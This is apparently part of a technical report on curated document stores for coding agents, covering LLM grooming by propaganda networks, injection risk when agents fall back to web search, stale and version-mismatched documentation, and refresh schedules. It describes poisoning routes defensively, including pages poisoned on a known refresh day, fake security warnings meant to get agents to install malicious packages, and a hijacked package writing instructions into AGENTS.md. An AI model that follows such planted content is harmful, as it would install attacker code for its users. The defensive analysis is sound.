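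In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming" and suggest that the network may intend chatbots to reproduce its claims.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less repetition. The researchers put 13 prompts about pro-Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. They think these cases came from data voids rather than successful grooming. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal check in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checks.

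The 33% and 5% figures don't necessarily conflict. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had spread, and some of these may have had little other coverage. Both studies used few prompts, and neither drew them at random from the questions people ask. An analysis in Lawfare combines the two explanations, arguing that once a false story has filled fringe websites, AI systems that search for its particular terms can reinforce it.

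The results of Alyukov and colleagues are reassuring for a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions, but less so for an agent that searches the web only when its local store has no answer. If false claims get through mainly where reliable sources are scarce, the average rate across all questions understates the risk for the questions that the agent takes to the web.

In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 lookups, and one in every 1,000 live reads contains an injection. With no store, the agent can expect one injection. A store with 85% coverage leaves 150 live reads, which cuts the expected number to 0.15. But if injections are five times as common on the uncovered questions, the expected number is 150 × 5/1,000, or 0.75. If the agent also goes online for the 10% of covered questions where its search of the store fails, that adds 85 live reads at the lower rate, for a total of about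 0.84.

| Arrangement | Live reads | Expected injections | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No store, one injection per 1,000 reads throughout | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 85% coverage, same rate on all questions | 150 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 85% coverage, five times the rate on uncovered questions | 150 | 0.75 | 53% |
| The same, with 10% of stored answers not found | 235 | 0.84 | 57% |

The drop from 1 to 0.75 understates the store's benefit. If uncovered questions carry five times the risk, an agent without a store would face that risk too, and could expect 0.85 + 0.75 = 1.6 injections. The store therefore removes just over half of the exposure. To remove 90% of the exposure at that level of risk, it would need about 98% coverage.

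Nobody appears to have measured how much more common injections are on uncovered questions, and the difference probably depends on why the store has a gap. If the team has just adopted a popular library and not yet copied its manual into the store, the web has plenty of good text and the risk may be no higher than usual. If the question concerns an obscure error message or a package nobody on the team recognises, the risk could be far more than five times as high.

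An operator can therefore choose a fallback for each type of gap. When the missing document has a known publisher, the agent can search a restricted index or send an isolated reader to the publisher's own site, and someone can add the document to the store later. When no known publisher covers the subject, the agent should abstain or ask a person. For a package such as requests-secure-v2, the person may find that the agent should not install it.

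## Staleness, refresh intervals and version-matched documents

A stored copy does not update when the thing it describes changes. Suppose the upload function sends files to a hosted service, and the provider raises its limit from 5 megabytes to 10. If the operator copied the documentation the day before, the store now holds a false limit, even though nobody attacked it and every field of the page's provenance label is accurate. The statement is stale, meaning that it was true when the operator copied it but no longer is.

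A genuine document can also mislead an agent if it describes a different version of the software from the one the project uses. If version 5 of a library changed the arguments of its upload function, code written from the version 5 manual may fail in a project that still runs version 4.2. That project needs the version 4.2 manual, but refreshing the store could replace it with the newer one.

Sometimes the store lacks a correction to a document it holds. For example, the maintainers of a manual may discover that one of its code samples lets strangers upload harmful programs, and publish a warning. The sample isn't stale in the strict sense, because it was never safe, but the agent may keep copying it until the warning reaches the store. Delay is especially dangerous here because attackers can read the warning too.

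### How outdated passages mislead models

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) created 96,124 questions about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. They kept the old and new passages for each question and tested three open models on a sample of 10,000 questions. In the prompt, they gave the current date and the date each document was last modified, and told the model to prefer the latest information.

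The table compares two sets of three passages. The first contains the current passage and two irrelevant ones. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of the irrelevant ones.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
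| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The best order for the passages depended on the model. When the context held only the current and outdated passages, the larger Llama answered correctly 90% of the time with the newest first and 75% with the newest last. Qwen was more accurate with the newest last, at 70% compared with 42% when it came first.

Search software can rank older documents lower, but it then loses some current ones too. When Ouyang and colleagues added an age penalty to keyword ranking, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%.

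These models date from 2024, but newer ones can make the same mistake. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had been reversed. For each model, they counted only the questions it answered correctly without documents, then gave it one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

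When a Llama model and a Qwen model received an outdated document without comment, they abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct answers. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, they abandoned 66% and 75%. Operators often give agents an instruction like this to make them use the store, but it makes a stale store more harmful. Models lost the smallest share of correct answers on software questions, at 17% to 35% across four open models under the stronger instruction.

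A coding agent can sometimes recover from outdated instructions by running its code, but the failure may not be visible. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested Claude Code on projects with outdated instructions, including an old command for running the tests. In 64 of 80 runs, the agent made at least one call that ran no tests. Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error because the agent had passed the output through a second command, which reported success. The agents still fixed the assigned bug, with some extra work.

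### Old and new copies in the same store

Refreshing a store can add a new copy of a document without removing the old one, and ranking won't reliably favour the newer copy. As *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to the question.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval with 892 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the store kept every version of each fact, ranking by embeddings put an outdated statement first for 53% of questions.

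Ranking the current statement first wasn't enough to prevent wrong answers when older versions were also in the context. Murshed compared two stores, one that kept older versions of a statement and one that overwrote them. For each of 468 test questions, both stores returned the same statement first, and it was the current one for 98.9% of the questions. The first store also returned older versions, which filled lower places in the context. Qwen 2.5 14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly with that store and 98.3% with the store that overwrote old versions. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68.4% and 97.9%.

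Adding the year to each statement nearly eliminated the difference. Qwen scored 98.3% with both stores, and GLM scored 97.2% with the overwritten store and 95.7% with the other. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone helped little, but they supplied a single document, while Murshed's models could usually compare an old statement with a newer one. A model can't tell from a 2023 date on a single document whether anything has replaced it. The HoH result is harder to explain, since those models had both versions with dates. Perhaps the dates helped less because they recorded when someone last edited the document, not when the fact changed.

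Stating when a document stopped applying works better than giving only its date. Ahmed and colleagues gave models 50 old documents and asked about a time before or after each one was superseded. With an end date, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. Provenance labels should therefore record when a document was superseded and what replaced it.

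Software also has to act on these labels. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system that marks superseded facts as invalid but ignores the marks in its default search. On a sample of 150 facts, a model answered 59.3% of questions correctly using the default search and 89.3% when the search put valid facts first.

Deleting old text is also risky. In another of Murshed's tests, a small model decided which stored facts a new statement had replaced. It sometimes deleted unrelated facts, and for 13.3% of the facts no version appeared in the search results. A document store can usually avoid this problem by treating a new copy from the same address as a replacement. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a store that limits searches to the latest snapshot but keeps earlier ones. The operator could restore an earlier copy after a bad refresh, and the agent wouldn't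 see both copies at once. Matching addresses doesn't catch an outside tutorial that repeats the old upload limit, so the operator also needs to check documents that copy facts from the replaced page.

### When the newest document is the wrong one

Software projects often specify an exact version of each library and keep it for years, because an upgrade can break other code. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 dependency files on GitHub and found substantial use of versions several years old for the popular Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy.

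A model's training data mixes code and documentation from many of these versions. Cipollone and colleagues asked 13 models to complete real calls to the three libraries without using tools. Adding a description of the right function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the library's version number did not raise it further. An operator therefore can't solve the problem just by telling the model which version the project uses.

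The agent needs the documentation for that version, preferably in full. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries that appeared after December 2023. Given only a short note about each change, the models tried to follow it 74.64% of the time, and the code ran in 42.55% of those attempts. When they were also given full documentation, the code ran in 66.36% of attempts. The models included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current ones would probably do better. But a store that keeps only release notes, though quicker to review, may leave out details the agent needs.

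The search also has to select the right version. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives the example of a question about a function in Node.js 15.14.0. Ordinary search returned passages from versions 14, 15 and 16, which disagreed about whether the function was stable. On 20 questions about particular versions, 55% of answers were correct with ordinary embedding search and 100% with a system that tracked versions. The test was small, with 34 documents and a difference of nine questions, but it is clear enough that ordinary search did worse because it mixed versions.

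If the provenance label includes a version field, software can read the version number from the project's dependency file and search only the matching documents. The model then doesn't have to choose between versions.

Two benchmarks run the code a model writes to test whether it works. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) requires code that runs with a particular library version, and Ashik and colleagues report that leading models succeeded 48% to 51% of the time. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) installs an older version of a library, so code written for the newer version can fail. An operator could use tests like these to check whether the store supplies the right manual, which would be more direct than asking questions about the manual's text.

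### Documentation shipped inside Next.js

Next.js, a framework for building web applications, includes its documentation in the software package, so installing a particular version also puts that version's documentation on the programmer's disk.

The decision followed tests by Vercel, the company that develops Next.js. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes coding tasks that used Next.js 16 features missing from models' training data. Vercel compared two ways of supplying the documentation. One was a skill, a package of instructions and documents that an agent can open when it decides it needs them. The other was an index in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that is always in the agent's context. The index listed local documentation files, which the agent could open in full as needed.

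Vercel counted a task as successful only if the application built, passed an automated check for common coding errors, and behaved correctly in tests.

| Arrangement | Passed overall | Build | Error check | Behaviour tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 84% | 95% | 63% |
| Skill, used at the agent's discretion | 53% | 84% | 89% | 58% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% | 95% | 100% | 84% |
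| Index always in the context | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without an instruction to use the skill, the agent did not open it in 56% of cases. With one, it opened the skill in at least 95% of cases, but its performance depended on the wording. When Vercel told the agent that it must open the skill, the agent concentrated on the documentation and overlooked parts of the project. It did better when told to explore the project first. With the index, the agent did not have to decide whether to open the skill, and Vercel compressed the index from about 40 kilobytes to 8 without lowering the pass rate.

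Vercel ran these tests on its own product and doesn't give the number of tasks. All the percentages in the table would fit 19 tasks, in which case the index beat the instructed skill by only four. Even 19 successes out of 19 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. The tests measured whether the code was correct but didn't measure the agent's safety. They included no attacker and no comparison with live web search.

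The result still matters for security, because a store protects an agent only if the agent reads it. An agent that doesn't consult the store may write code from memory or, if it has a web tool, search for the same information online. Keeping a short index in the context uses few tokens and makes this less likely.

Next.js (2026) announced in March that version 16.2 included the full documentation as plain text files. New projects got an AGENTS.md file with an instruction for agents to read those files before writing code. From version 16.3, the development software writes and updates this instruction when it detects a coding agent. According to Next.js, the bundled files replaced its earlier knowledge skills and the reference tools in its MCP server. Projects on 16.1 or earlier can run a command that downloads the matching documentation.

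This arrangement has most of the properties of a local curated store. The files can be read without a network request, their text stays fixed until the programmer upgrades, and the framework's maintainers choose what goes in. The programmer already runs the maintainers' code, so reading their manual doesn't require trusting another publisher. But an attacker who took over the package could change the manual and also write instructions into AGENTS.md, as Next.js does legitimately. A reviewer should therefore check automatic changes to that file as carefully as changes to code.

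The bundled documentation has gaps too. According to the Next.js guide for coding agents, the pages about individual error messages are available only online. Some error messages link to those pages, so an agent that follows a link leaves the local collection and reads live text from the web.

A manual that matches the installed version also can't include warnings about flaws discovered after that version's release. Next.js has a separate, experimental feature that shows programmers reminders about security upgrades when they run or build an application.

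### A simple model of refreshing

An operator can estimate how much of a store is stale from how often its facts change and how often the store refreshes. In an illustrative model, each fact changes at random at an average rate r, and the operator recopies everything every T days.

The chance that a fact has changed by the time its copy is a days old is 1 − e^(−ra). At a random moment, the copy is equally likely to be any age from 0 to T. Averaging over those ages gives the chance that a stored statement is stale:

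S = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

For a fact that changes every two years on average, r is 1/730 per day, and S is about 2% with a 30-day refresh. For a fact that changes monthly, S is about 36% with the same refresh.

A waiting period before admission, which gives others time to notice a poisoned document, makes every copy older. If the operator holds each new copy for w days, the copies in use are between w and w + T days old, and the formula becomes

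S = 1 − e^(−rw) × (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

| Refresh interval | Changes every two years, no wait | Changes every two years, 14-day wait | Changes monthly, no wait | Changes monthly, 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.5% | 2% | 11% | 44% |
| 30 days | 2% | 4% | 36% | 60% |
| 90 days | 6% | 8% | 68% | 80% |

A two-week wait leaves few slow-changing facts stale. But if facts change monthly, a weekly refresh with the wait leaves more of them stale than a monthly refresh without it. Facts that change this fast are poor candidates for a reviewed store.

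A few fast-changing facts can account for most of the errors. If 10% of the facts change monthly and 90% change every two years, a 30-day refresh with no wait leaves about 5.5% of the store stale, and the fast-changing facts make up two-thirds of that.

Real documentation changes in bursts rather than at random. A new release may alter 50 pages in one day, and then nothing may change for months. If a project stays on version 4.2 and the store holds the manual for 4.2, new releases don't make that manual stale. The random-change model fits hosted services better, because their owners can change them without asking users.

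### Refreshing often or rarely

If an operator refreshes the store daily and admits the copies immediately, a poisoned page can enter within hours of appearing, before anyone notices it. With a 30-day interval, changes are on average 15 days old when the operator copies them, which gives other readers more time to find a problem.

A long refresh interval is a poor substitute for a waiting period. Suppose a publisher's page is poisoned for one day and then corrected. A daily refresh will copy the poisoned version and keep it for a day. A refresh every 30 days has only a 1 in 30 chance of copying it, but will then keep it for 30 days. If the timing is random, the store holds the poisoned version for one day on average in both cases. But an attacker who knows the schedule can poison the page on the day of a refresh, and the longer interval then gives them 30 days of exposure instead of one.

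A waiting period longer than a day would keep this page out altogether. Short refresh intervals with a fixed wait are therefore usually safer than long intervals without one, though they require more review.

Neither arrangement delivers security warnings well. With a 30-day refresh and a 14-day wait, a warning takes 29 days on average to reach the store and can take 44. Until then, the agent may keep recommending the unsafe upload sample.

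### Expiry dates and separate schedules

An expiry date is the date by which someone must check a document again. It isn't a prediction that the document will become false on that day, since nobody usually knows when that will happen. An operator can choose the date from the share of stale statements they will accept. When rT is small, S is roughly rT/2, so keeping S below a target p requires

T ≈ 2p / r

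A 5% staleness target with no waiting period requires checking facts that change every two years about every 73 days, and facts that change monthly about every three days. With a 14-day wait, the monthly facts can't meet the target, because about 37% have already changed by the time they enter the store.

When a document expires, the software can hide it or show it with a warning. A warning preserves coverage, but Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a document as outdated and followed it anyway. Ouyang and colleagues found that models gave more wrong answers when they retrieved only outdated passages than when they retrieved nothing useful. Hiding expired documents is therefore safer when a wrong answer could do serious damage, although the agent must then use its fallback. For a minor formatting question, the old page with a warning may be good enough.

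A single schedule for the whole store would check some documents too often and others too rarely. A team might instead start with something like this:

| Type of source | When to refresh | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Manual for an installed library | At each upgrade, with a monthly check for corrections | 14 days, or until the upgrade if that is later |
| Documentation for a hosted service | Weekly | A few days |
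| Published technical standard | Yearly, or when a new edition appears | 14 days |
| Security warnings | Daily or more often | None for warnings from a verified publisher |
| Prices and service status | Not stored | Not applicable |

The intervals are suggestions, and a team should adjust them after seeing how often its sources change. It can work this out from the version history that the operator keeps for rollback. If 20 pages changed a total of 10 times in a year, each page changed on average once every two years.

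Security warnings need a faster route into the store, but an attacker could use that route to send a fake warning that gets agents to replace a safe package with a malicious one. The operator can limit this risk by withdrawing a document or blocking a package as soon as an urgent warning arrives, while still putting any replacement text or package through normal review. The team would then lose some working time to a false warning, because the agent couldn't use the upload function until someone had checked the warning, but the attacker couldn't choose what the agent installed instead.
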